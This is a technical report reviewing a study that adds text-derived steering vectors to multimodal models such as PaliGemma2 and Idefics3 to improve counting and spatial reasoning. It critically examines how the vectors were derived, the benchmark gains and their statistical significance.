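# Steering multimodal language models with vectors derived from text

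## Multimodal models, their text backbone and steering vectors

In this report, a multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by taking a trained text-only language model, called the text backbone, attaching a component that processes images, and training the combination further on images and text. Steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

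In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gan, Fu and colleagues at the University of Southern California took steering vectors for concepts such as "spatial relationship" and "counting" from text backbones and added them inside the multimodal models built from those backbones. Multimodal models miscount objects and confuse left with right, and they tend to do better when the same problem is given as text. The researchers tested whether the text-derived vectors could correct such errors, and accuracy rose on several visual tests. They released the preprint in May 2025 and described the work that year in a LessWrong post with the same title. In July 2026 they published it, with a revised abstract, as a long paper at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics.

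### How an image enters a language model

A text-only language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every list without changing its length. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

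An image has no words to look up, so a separate network, the image encoder, supplies the numbers. All the multimodal models in the study use the same encoder, SigLIP-So400m, which has about 400 million weights and was trained to match images to their texts. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind connected this encoder to the company's Gemma 2 language models. The encoder divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 32 rows of 32 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one list of numbers for each of the 1,024 squares. A linear projection, which is a single matrix multiplication, then converts each list to the length the language model uses. The resulting image tokens go in front of the question's text tokens, and the language model processes them all as one sequence.

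From that point, image tokens pass through the same layers as words. But an image token doesn't match any entry in the vocabulary, and the projection doesn't necessarily map a red patch close to the vector for the word "red".

Idefics3, a model from Hugging Face, follows the same plan but differs in the details. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model cuts a large image into tiles of 364 by 364 pixels. The encoder turns each tile into 676 lists of numbers, and the connector between encoder and language model merges these in groups of four, which leaves 169 image tokens per tile. A reduced copy of the whole image follows the tiles, to preserve the overall layout. At the model's default setting, a square image becomes sixteen tiles and one copy, or 2,873 image tokens. In both designs the encoder processes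 the image without access to the question, so any processing that depends on the question has to happen later, inside the language model.

Once the parts are joined, the model needs further training because the language model has never processed the projection's output. The amount of this training matters for the rest of this report. Steiner and colleagues trained the joined model on one billion multimodal examples at low resolution and then on 50 million at 448 pixels, leaving every weight trainable, including those of the text backbone. The study used the "mix" versions, which were trained further on a mixture of tasks. For Idefics3, by contrast, Laurençon and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model while they trained the new connector. They then changed the two only through low-rank updates, which are corrections to the weights with far fewer trainable parameters than the weights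 themselves.

The study worked with three pairs of models:

| Multimodal model | Text backbone | Training of the backbone on images | Attention between image and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | All weights free | In both directions |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Gemma-2-9B | All weights free | In both directions |
| Idefics3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Frozen at first, then low-rank updates | Later tokens see earlier ones only |

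For the third pair, Hugging Face's model card, *Idefics3 8B Llama3*, gives the parent as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The two PaliGemma2 models instead start from the raw Gemma 2 models, before any such training.

### Two patterns of attention

The last column of the table concerns attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Within a layer, attention updates each token's hidden state with information from the hidden states of other tokens. A mask, fixed by the model's design, determines which tokens each token can receive information from.

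PaliGemma2 keeps the attention mask of its predecessor. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) let all image and question tokens attend to one another, while answer tokens attend only to earlier tokens. The model can therefore adjust its representation of the image to the question. The team also trained versions in which image tokens could attend only to earlier tokens, which worked, but clearly less well.

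In Idefics3, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. When the image comes first, as in the example code on the model card, the question cannot change the image's hidden states at any layer. Suppose the picture shows a cup and a bowl, and one user asks what colour the cup is while another asks which side of the bowl it stands on. In Idefics3, the patches that cover the cup have identical hidden states for both questions, so the model can select what is relevant to each question only at the question and answer tokens. In PaliGemma2, the hidden states of those patches can differ between the two questions.

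This affects how to interpret a steering experiment. Adding a vector to the question's tokens at layer 5 of PaliGemma2 begins to change the image tokens by layer 6, because they attend to the question. In Idefics3, the same step leaves the image's hidden states unchanged, so any effect on the answer has to come from how later tokens use the image. The study reports both cases as steering of text tokens, although they are rather different interventions.

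### What adding a vector does

The operation itself is one line. Gan and colleagues choose a layer, take the hidden state h of a token there, and replace it with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the strength, is a single number that sets how far to move along v.

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (4, 4), v = (2, −1) and α = 0.4. Then h' = h + αv = (4.8, 3.6), which keeps most of the original hidden state. Setting α = 0 leaves h unchanged, α = 1 gives (6, 3), and α = 10 gives (24, −6), where little of the original remains. A good strength is large enough to alter the later layers' calculations but small enough to leave the token's own content usable.

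The size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α. In the example v has length 2.24, so α = 0.4 moves the hidden state by about 0.9. If v is first shrunk to length 1, the same move requires an α of about 0.9. The effect of the push also depends on the length of h, because a push that overwhelms a short hidden state barely changes a long one. For vectors of length 1, the researchers tried strengths from 10 to 60 in the PaliGemma2 models but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose hidden states are much shorter on average. For vectors that kept their natural length, they tried 0.1 to 1.0 in all three models. A strength of 50 in one model may therefore have an effect comparable to a strength of 1 in another.

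Steering adds the same vector v to each steered token. In PaliGemma2, that means all 1,024 image tokens, whether the patch shows the cup, the bowl or bare table. Because v comes from text and doesn't change between pictures, it adds no information about the particular picture. If it helps the model answer correctly, it must do so by changing how the model uses information already in the image tokens or the question.

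The researchers applied their vectors to the image tokens alone, the text tokens alone, or both. They never steered the output token, because they wanted to alter the model's internal representation of the input rather than push the answer directly. This precaution is sensible but partial, because the answer still draws on the steered tokens through attention. A vector for "red" on the image tokens could therefore make the model more likely to answer "red", whether or not it changed how the model processed the picture.

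### Why the vectors come from text

One could look for steering vectors directly in the multimodal model. The usual method needs contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ in the concept of interest and in as little else as possible. Text pairs are easy to write, for example by changing "left" to "right" in "the cup is left of the bowl". The visual equivalent is two photographs with the same cup, bowl, table and light, in which only the positions differ. Such pairs are hard to collect in quantity, and Gan and colleagues give their scarcity as one reason why steering had spread so little from text-only to multimodal models. The one earlier attempt they knew of, VTI by Liu and colleagues, built its vectors from paired multimodal inputs.

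Ready-made tools also exist for text models. Two of the study's three methods for deriving vectors need only a few labelled sentences, and the third uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and some of those directions match concepts a person can name. Training a full set takes a lot of computation. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs to cover every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of hidden states. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 more for Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*. Both groups published their dictionaries for anyone to use.

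The supply has since grown to include Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 and which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). If directions from a text backbone keep working in the multimodal model, researchers don't have to repeat this work for each new model built on the same backbone.

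### Transfer across training and transfer across modality

That "if" contains two assumptions, and they can fail separately.

One uncertainty is whether a vector from the text backbone still works in the multimodal model, which has the same layers and width but whose weights have changed with further training. A direction that marked spatial relations in Gemma-2-2B might mark something else, or nothing in particular, after a billion multimodal examples. There is some reason for optimism, because performance fell dramatically when Beyer and colleagues reset parts of the pretrained model and trained them afresh. Multimodal training evidently builds on what the backbone had learned, but this doesn't show that any given direction keeps its meaning. The SAE vectors for Idefics3 must keep their meaning through Meta's instruction training as well as the later training on images, because He and colleagues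 trained their dictionaries on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

The other assumption is that the vector transfers across modalities. The backbone's vector describes hidden states of words. To work on an image token, it must have the matching effect on the hidden state of an image patch, a kind of input the backbone never received. The multimodal model could well work differently. It might represent the redness of a patch along one direction and the word "red" along another, with later layers translating between them. Such a model could still name colours well, but a "red" vector from text would have no sensible effect on its image tokens.

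Which tokens the researchers steer determines which assumption they test. Steering only the text tokens tests transfer across training but not across modality, because the vector is derived from text and added to text, and only the weights have changed in between. This is true even in PaliGemma2, where the image tokens also change, because they change through ordinary attention to the question and the vector is never added to them. Steering only the image tokens requires both kinds of transfer. If it fails but the text tokens respond to the same vector, the problem is probably transfer across modality. If both fail, the direction may not have survived training. Steering all the tokens is the least informative option, since the text tokens alone could account for any gain.

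The study's wording does not always distinguish between the two. The 2025 preprint lists among its contributions that representations from the backbone remain effective after vision-language training, which is a claim about training. The abstract of the ACL version describes "a novel cross-modal transfer". Only the experiments on image tokens can support that description. Gains from steering text tokens, however large, are not evidence for it.

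## Deriving a visual concept's direction from text

Gan and colleagues built vectors for four concepts: spatial relationship, counting, attribute and entity. For each concept they collected 20 short sentences and marked one word in each, the anchor word, that expresses it. Four of the pairs are:

| Concept | Sentence | Anchor word |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relationship | She put the book under the chair | under |
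| Counting | The teacher counted five children | five |
| Attribute | The red car stopped at the light | red |
| Entity | The dog barked at the mailman | dog |

The researchers passed the sentences through the text backbone and recorded the words' hidden states. Each of their three methods turns these hidden states into one vector per concept and layer. A vector from layer 12 of the backbone then goes into layer 12 of the multimodal model.

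### Sparse autoencoder directions

An SAE approximates a hidden state x as a sum of directions from its dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Here d₁ to d_N are the directions, b is a constant, and the activation fᵢ measures how much of direction i the hidden state contains. The SAE computes each activation from x using learned numbers wᵢ and cᵢ:

fᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The function σ sets low values to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty makes each word activate only a small part of the dictionary. The dictionaries in the study hold about 16,000 directions per layer for the Gemma 2 models and 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B.

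Gan and colleagues began their search for counting directions with the ones most active on each anchor word, such as "three" and "five". Activity alone is a poor guide, because a direction can be highly active on a word for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that many of the most active directions in Gemma 2 capture things like punctuation. For an instruction to answer in the JSON data format, two of the most active directions concerned API requests and programming arrays, and steering with those two brought no improvement.

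Gan and colleagues therefore added a filter. They gave o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, a definition of the concept, an explanation of the candidate direction and the five passages that activate it most. They then asked whether the direction matches the concept. They scaled the surviving directions u₁ to u_k to length 1 and averaged them:

v = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k) / k

Fewer than 10 directions per layer remained for each concept, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model encodes these concepts sparsely. The procedure also keeps the number low, since only the top few directions for 20 anchor words were candidates.

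The filter is limited because it relies on the text that activates a direction, and adding that direction to hidden states may have a different effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a direction in Gemma-2-2B that responds to an AI's disclaimers about itself. When they subtracted it at moderate strength, the model replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice, which would have been hard to predict from the direction's label.

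### Mean shift

Mean shift needs no dictionary. It is the average hidden state of the anchor words minus the average hidden state of the other words in the same sentences, which serve as control words:

m = (1/K) Σ h(wⱼ) − (1/|S|) Σ h(t)

The first sum runs over the K = 20 anchor words wⱼ, and the second over all words t in the control set S. In the sentence about the book, the anchor is "under" and the controls are "she", "put", "the", "book", "the" and "chair". Taking the controls from the same sentences removes some of what the anchors share with their surroundings, such as the style of short descriptive sentences.

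Suppose hidden states had only two entries, the anchor words averaged (6, 3) and the control words averaged (2, 2). Then m = (6, 3) − (2, 2) = (4, 1). Adding m at strength 1 to every control word's hidden state would move their average to that of the anchor words, and strength 0.5 would move it halfway. Strength works this way because Gan and colleagues chose not to rescale m.

### Linear probe

The third method trains a linear classifier to tell anchor words from control words. The classifier draws a flat boundary between the two groups. The steering vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the anchor side.

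With so few examples the classifier needs help. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, countless boundaries separate 20 anchor words perfectly from a hundred or so control words, and many of them rely on accidents of the sample. Gan and colleagues first reduce the hidden states to d = K/2 = 10 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. If the rows of the matrix Q are those ten directions, the classifier works on hQᵀ instead of h. It yields a vector v of ten numbers, which the researchers convert back to full length:

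v′ = Qᵀv

PCA selects directions by how much the words vary along them, without regard to the concept. If the concept shows up mainly along a direction of small variation, PCA discards that direction before the classifier is trained.

The probe's vector can also point in quite a different direction from the mean shift vector. For example, anchor words might differ from control words by 4 units along one axis, where all words vary widely, and by 1 unit along another, where they hardly vary. Mean shift points mostly along the first axis. The probe relies more on the second, because a small but consistent difference separates the groups better. This makes the probe good at recognizing anchor words, but adding its vector to another word's hidden state does not necessarily make that state resemble an anchor word's.

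### Searching for a layer and a strength

None of the methods determines where to add the vector or how strongly. To narrow down the layers, Gan and colleagues cut off attention to the image tokens after a given layer and measured how much accuracy fell. A small drop means that the model has already extracted the necessary information from the image by that layer. They therefore searched layers 5 to 20 in PaliGemma2-3B and Idefics3-8B, and layers 15 to 30 in PaliGemma2-10B.

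The researchers tried all 96 combinations of sixteen layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions from the relevant category of CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images, and kept the combination with the highest accuracy. They set aside another 150 questions per category for testing. They repeated the search with steering applied to text tokens, image tokens and both together, where "both" covers every input token except special ones such as the marker that opens the sequence.

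The vectors therefore come from text alone, but the search for the best layer and strength uses several hundred image questions with known answers. For spatial relations in PaliGemma2-3B, the search selected layer 5 and strength 1.0. Layer 5 was the earliest layer tested, and 1.0 was the highest strength tested for vectors of natural length, so a better setting may lie outside the range.

SAE and probe vectors have length 1, so their strengths have to suit the length of each model's hidden states. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of about 772 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 35 at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, both in their instruction-trained versions. The highest strength in the search for PaliGemma2, 60, is about 8% of the Gemma length, and the highest for Idefics3, 1.2, is about 3% of the Llama length. These percentages are rough, because training on images may have changed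 the lengths and image tokens may differ from words. A mean-shift vector needs no such adjustment because it is the difference between two averages of hidden states, which puts it on the model's scale already, so one range of strengths serves all three models.

### Value directions and topic directions

A steering vector can help a model answer a question in at least two ways. It can represent a particular answer, such as "red" or "left" (a value direction), or the kind of property the question is about, such as colour or spatial relations (a topic direction).

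Gan and colleagues demonstrated the first kind with colours. They gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image, added an SAE direction for "red" from Gemma-2-9B to all the image tokens at layer 20, and tracked the probability of each colour word as the answer. The answer was still yellow-orange at strength 25, but became orange near 50 and red beyond 75. In further tests at layers 17 to 20, a "blue" vector shifted the answer from green through teal to blue for a green image, and from red through purple to blue for a red one. A "red" vector shifted the answer for a purple image through pink to red.

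The researchers conclude that the text-derived direction changes how the model perceives the image. The intermediate colours give this some support, because a steered yellow-orange patch seems to act like a redder patch. But the word "orange" is also related to both "yellow" and "red", so a vector that only made "red" and similar words more likely could produce the same sequence.

The demonstration also lacks a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show whether adding any vector that large disturbs the answer. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes this control for emotions. The researchers added image-derived vectors for particular emotions to the image tokens. In one model, this moved the matching emotion's score by about 5 in either direction and the other emotions' scores by about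 1.5 the opposite way. Random vectors of equal length moved the scores by 0.3 at most. Value directions can therefore have specific effects when added to image tokens, at least when the directions come from images.

Colours suit such experiments because the answers occupy separate directions. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe for each of six colours on the output of the projection, before the language model's first layer. In each of three models, the probes' average accuracy across the colours was at least 99.6% on new images. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) hypothesises that text models represent spatial relations in a similar way, with separate directions for "left", "above" and "in front" and combinations of these for other relations. "Below", for example, could be the negative of the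 "above" direction.

If that is roughly right, averaging over many spatial words removes most of what is specific to each relation. For example, if the hidden state of "above" is t + s, where t is what all spatial words share and s is specific to "above", and the hidden state of "below" is t − s, then their average is t, a topic direction. The SAE method also tends to favour topic directions, because o3-mini is instructed to prefer directions that respond to a variety of words over those that respond to only one.

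A topic direction is the same for every picture, so it cannot determine which answer is right. A value direction for "left" would not solve the problem either, because it would correct some answers where the cup is on the left and make others wrong where it is on the right. At high strength, the model would always answer "left" and get half of a balanced test right. In the colour demonstration, "red" was also the wrong answer for the picture.

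*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives a vector that changes how a model uses an image without encoding an answer. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states of an object's image tokens when the question is about that object and when it is not. In one test, the model was shown a picture with a single green shape and asked how many green shapes there were. Adding the vector to the image tokens of a blue cross made the model answer "2". The vector changes the count by marking an object as relevant to the question, not by encoding a number or a colour.

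Gan and colleagues, by contrast, add the same vector to every image token, so the vector cannot single out an object. Their spatial vector would have to have a more general effect, perhaps making later layers rely more on the positions that the image tokens already encode.

The cancellation is also unlikely to be complete with only 20 sentences. If "on" appears among the anchor words more often than "under", the average keeps some of "on". Similarly, a counting vector built from words like "three" and "five" may favour small numbers. Such a vector would mix a value direction into the topic direction, which could raise accuracy on a test where the favoured answers are common.

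### What the control words leave in

Another problem is that anchor words differ from control words in more than the concept. The spatial anchors "on" and "under" are prepositions, while their controls are mostly articles, nouns, pronouns and verbs. The counting anchors are number words. Subtracting the controls therefore leaves a mixture of the concept and the word class, so the "counting" vector may partly represent the class of number words.

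Some of the control words in the table's sentences express the concept itself. In "The teacher counted five children", "counted" is a control word, so mean shift subtracts part of its hidden state from the counting vector, even though it is the only word that refers to the act of counting. In "The dog barked at the mailman", the mailman is as much an entity as the dog but is among the controls, so the entity vector loses some of what it is meant to capture.

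The probe has the same problem, since it is trained on the same two groups of words. The SAE method avoids the subtraction, but a direction that responds to number words in general could easily pass the filter as a direction for counting. Such a vector might raise accuracy on questions with numeric answers by making number words more likely, so higher accuracy would not show that the model counts objects any better.

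Contrast pairs isolate a concept more cleanly. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) averages the differences between the hidden states of the two members of each pair. Whatever the two members share, including grammar, cancels out. A topic such as spatial relations is harder to isolate than a value such as "left", because replacing "left" with "right" changes the relation but not the topic. For the topic, one could pair "the cup is on the table" with "the cup is of the table's colour", although these sentences differ in more than the concept.

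### SAE directions against simple averages

Researchers already disagreed about whether SAE directions steer text-only models as well as simple averages do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope directions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

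They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a passage, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE direction | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The probe and the difference between averages are almost equal at detection, but the difference between averages steers more than twice as well. This fits the geometry of the two methods, since a direction that separates words cleanly is not necessarily a good one to add when steering. All three vector methods do far worse than prompting, which instructs the model to include the concept.

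Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor result to their labels, which a language model had written and which often described single words instead of broader ideas. Later work supports this explanation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports higher AxBench scores in three models from selecting directions by a measure based on the model's confidence in its next token. *From Input to Output* (2026) also considers each direction's effect on the output, and reports a 23.2% improvement over unselected directions in Gemma-2-2B.

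The most direct reply came from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each SAE direction in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured how well its activity on a post predicted a tag such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags and directions with little effect on the output, then steered with the 50 best matches per site. On several sites the scores came close to 0.615, the average Wu and colleagues had reported in AxBench for low-rank updates trained on each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested randomly chosen directions with their original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The improvement therefore seems to come from choosing and labelling the directions better.

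The reply is only a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen concede that SAE steering, which they describe as a controlled form of damage to the model, still does not fully match prompting. Their comparison also somewhat favours the SAEs, because they steered towards concepts for which they had already found a well-matched direction, while Wu and colleagues fixed the list of concepts first. Prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler labels.

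Whether SAEs or averages work better also depends on the task. Xie found that, in Gemma 2, SAE directions were better than average differences at eliciting step-by-step solutions to maths problems. For JSON output, the average difference did better, producing valid answers 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best single SAE direction. We can't tell from either result which method will do better on pictures. AxBench in particular scores a vector on whether it puts a concept into the answer, whereas a spatial-relationship vector has to help the model choose between "left" and "right".

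Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B well with directions from Llama Scope, the set of dictionaries that Gan and colleagues also used for Idefics3. The failure may be specific to their procedure or to the topics they chose. But if directions from these dictionaries have little specific effect even on text, an improvement in Idefics3 could come from adding any vector, whatever its direction. Only a comparison with random vectors of the same length could rule that out.

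## Whether steering improves visual understanding

Gan and colleagues measured accuracy mainly on CV-Bench, which has 2,638 multiple-choice questions about counting, spatial relations, depth and distance in images. Its makers built the questions from three existing image collections, according to *Why Far Looks Up* (2026). Gan and colleagues' main results cover counting and spatial relations. Each spatial question has two answer choices, so guessing gets half of these questions right. Guessing gets about 23% of the counting questions right, which have four to six choices each, according to *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026).

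The CV-Bench scores are for the 150 test questions in each category. The detailed figures in this section come from the 2025 preprint. Gan and colleagues report the same largest gains in the abstract of the ACL version.

### Results on CV-Bench

The table shows the percentage of correct answers without steering, with mean-shift vectors and with prompting.

| Task | Model | Unsteered | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Prompting |
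|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| Relations | PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Relations | Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-3B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-10B | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Counting | Idefics3-8B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

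Mean shift produced the largest gain on spatial relations, 7.3 points, in both PaliGemma2-3B and Idefics3. Gan and colleagues attribute PaliGemma2-3B's score of 83.3% to steering both image and text tokens in their discussion, but their table lists that score for steering text tokens alone and 81.3% for steering both.

The largest gain on counting is 3.3 points, from 59.3% to 62.7% in PaliGemma2-3B. The researchers attribute it to mean shift in both abstracts, but in the preprint's table it comes from the SAE vector, applied to both kinds of token. The largest gain from mean shift is 2.7 points. Counting is still hard for some newer models. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B was right 32.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 25.2% when asked directly for an exact number.

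The other two methods were less consistent than mean shift on relations. The SAE vector improved PaliGemma2-3B's score by up to 6.0 points and Idefics3's by up to 4.7, but did not improve PaliGemma2-10B's. The probe improved Idefics3's score by up to 5.3 points, but applying it to the text tokens lowered PaliGemma2-10B's by 2.0 points.

### What the gains amount to in questions

On 150 questions, the 7.3-point gain is 11 more correct answers (125 instead of 114), and the 3.3-point gain is five more (94 instead of 89).

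McNemar's test estimates whether a difference like this could be luck. It ignores the questions that both versions of the model get right and those that both get wrong. Let b be the number of questions that only the steered model answers correctly, c the number that only the unsteered model answers correctly, and n = b + c. If steering made no real difference, each of these n questions would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. When b is larger than c, the exact p-value is

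p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. This is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

For the counting gain, b − c = 5. The p-value is lowest if steering corrected five answers and spoiled none, which gives p = 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. If it corrected six and spoiled one, p is 0.125, and p keeps rising with each further spoiled answer. The best counting result on CV-Bench therefore cannot be significant on this test.

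The gain of 11 questions on spatial relations could be statistically significant, depending on how many right answers steering made wrong. If it spoiled none, p is about 0.001. If it spoiled seven and corrected 18, p is 0.043, and with more than seven spoiled, p is no longer below 0.05. Gan and colleagues don't report these counts for CV-Bench, but steering quite likely spoiled some answers. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors in text-only models had the intended effect on balance but often pushed individual examples the wrong way.

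The 7.3 is also the highest of 54 steered scores, which cover three models, two tasks, three methods and three choices of tokens. The best of that many would look good even if steering did little. The agreement between models is better evidence, since mean shift on the text tokens improved spatial accuracy in all three, by 11, 6 and 10 questions.

### Text tokens against image tokens

Averaged over the three models, mean shift had these effects in percentage points:

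| Steered tokens | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Image | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Both | +5.6 | +1.3 |

Most of the improvement on spatial relations comes from steering the question's text tokens, which does not test whether vectors derived from text transfer to images. Steering the image tokens alone gave a net gain of 8 correct answers out of 450 across the three models, including a net loss of one for PaliGemma2-10B. Steering both image and text tokens was no better on average than steering the text tokens alone.

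In Idefics3, steering the question's text tokens corrected a net 10 answers, twice as many as steering the image tokens. Because the image comes before the question, steering the question cannot change the image's hidden states. The model must have either made better use of the same representation of the image or improved in some way that has little to do with the image.

For counting, by contrast, steering image tokens helps more than steering text tokens. This would fit a vector that works on the image itself, but the gains are 8 and 3 questions out of 450, a difference too small to support that conclusion. The largest image-token gain on CV-Bench comes from the SAE vector, which raises Idefics3's accuracy on spatial relations from 73.3% to 78.0%. That is a net gain of seven questions, which would be statistically significant only if steering made at most one correct answer wrong.

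### The comparison with prompting

For the prompting baseline, Gan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 instructions of varying length for each concept and kept the one that scored best on the search questions. One of the spatial instructions was "Emphasize objects' positions relative to each other." Prompting changed accuracy on CV-Bench by between −2.0 and +2.0 points, whereas it had beaten every kind of steering vector in AxBench's tests of text-only models. Gan and colleagues suggest that a text prompt isn't enough to make a multimodal model understand an image better.

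That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. The prompts it used tell the model what to pay attention to and to answer with a single letter, so the model can't write out any reasoning first. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a prompt that makes the model write down the room's layout, the camera's path and each object's estimated position before it answers. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about indoor videos, this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 52.6 to 60.2. It helped two smaller models less, by 3.1 and 1.6 points. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score of one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 36.3 to 29.8.

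This result shows that prompts can improve spatial answers and that the kind of prompt matters a great deal. It comes from different models and a different test, so the same prompt might not help PaliGemma2. The steering study is best read as showing that steering did better than short instructions in models that had to answer immediately.

### Five other datasets

Gan and colleagues then applied the layer and strength that had worked best on CV-Bench, unchanged, to other datasets. What'sUp-A and What'sUp-B each have about 410 images of two household objects, and the model picks the caption that describes their arrangement. In What'sUp-A, one object is on, under, or to the left or right of the other. In What'sUp-B, the objects are closer in size, and the captions include "in front of" and "behind". The object localization part of BLINK has 122 questions about which of two bounding boxes fits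 an object better. For counting, the researchers sampled 500 questions from CLEVR, which shows computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and 200 from Super-CLEVR, a harder dataset that shows vehicles.

They adjusted only the choice of tokens. For this they used 50 questions from each What'sUp set and from CLEVR, and 25 from each of the other two, then tested on the rest. These are the scores before and after steering with mean shift:

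| Dataset | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 | +6.3 |
| What'sUp-B | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 | +3.8 |
| BLINK | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 | +4.3 |

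The average gain is 7.6 points for mean shift, 6.0 for SAE vectors, 3.9 for the probe and 1.0 for prompting. CLEVR accounts for a large share of these gains. Without it, mean shift averages about 4.6 points. Because the researchers do not list the chosen tokens beside these results, even the largest gains can't be counted as evidence of transfer from text to images.

The biggest spatial gain is the probe's 15.8 points on What'sUp-A, from 62.7% to 78.5% in PaliGemma2-3B. The same method did nothing for Idefics3. Mean shift helped each model on a different one of the two What'sUp sets. PaliGemma2-3B gained 12.7 points on the first and lost 0.3 on the second, while Idefics3 lost 0.3 on the first and gained 11.5 on the second. A vector that improved a model's general grasp of spatial relations would probably help at least somewhat on both sets. It seems more likely that the vector corrects a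 particular weakness that each model has on one set of images or captions.

The BLINK results are weaker than they look. After the researchers set 25 questions aside, 97 remained, so the best gain, 6.2 points, is a net gain of six correct answers. That would be statistically significant only if steering made no correct answers wrong. PaliGemma2-3B scored 41.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two boxes, and it stayed below 50% after steering. On Super-CLEVR, Idefics3 gained only four questions, and its scores probably include the 25 questions used to choose the tokens, because they fit a total of 200 questions but not 175.

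Gan and colleagues ran McNemar's test on What'sUp-A and CLEVR, where they had seen the largest improvements. Mean shift improved accuracy significantly in five of six cases, with p below 0.0001 in each. The exception was Idefics3 on What'sUp-A (p = 0.90). SAE vectors also improved accuracy significantly in five cases, the probe in four and prompting in two. Prompting lowered PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on What'sUp-A by 3.4 points (p = 0.004).

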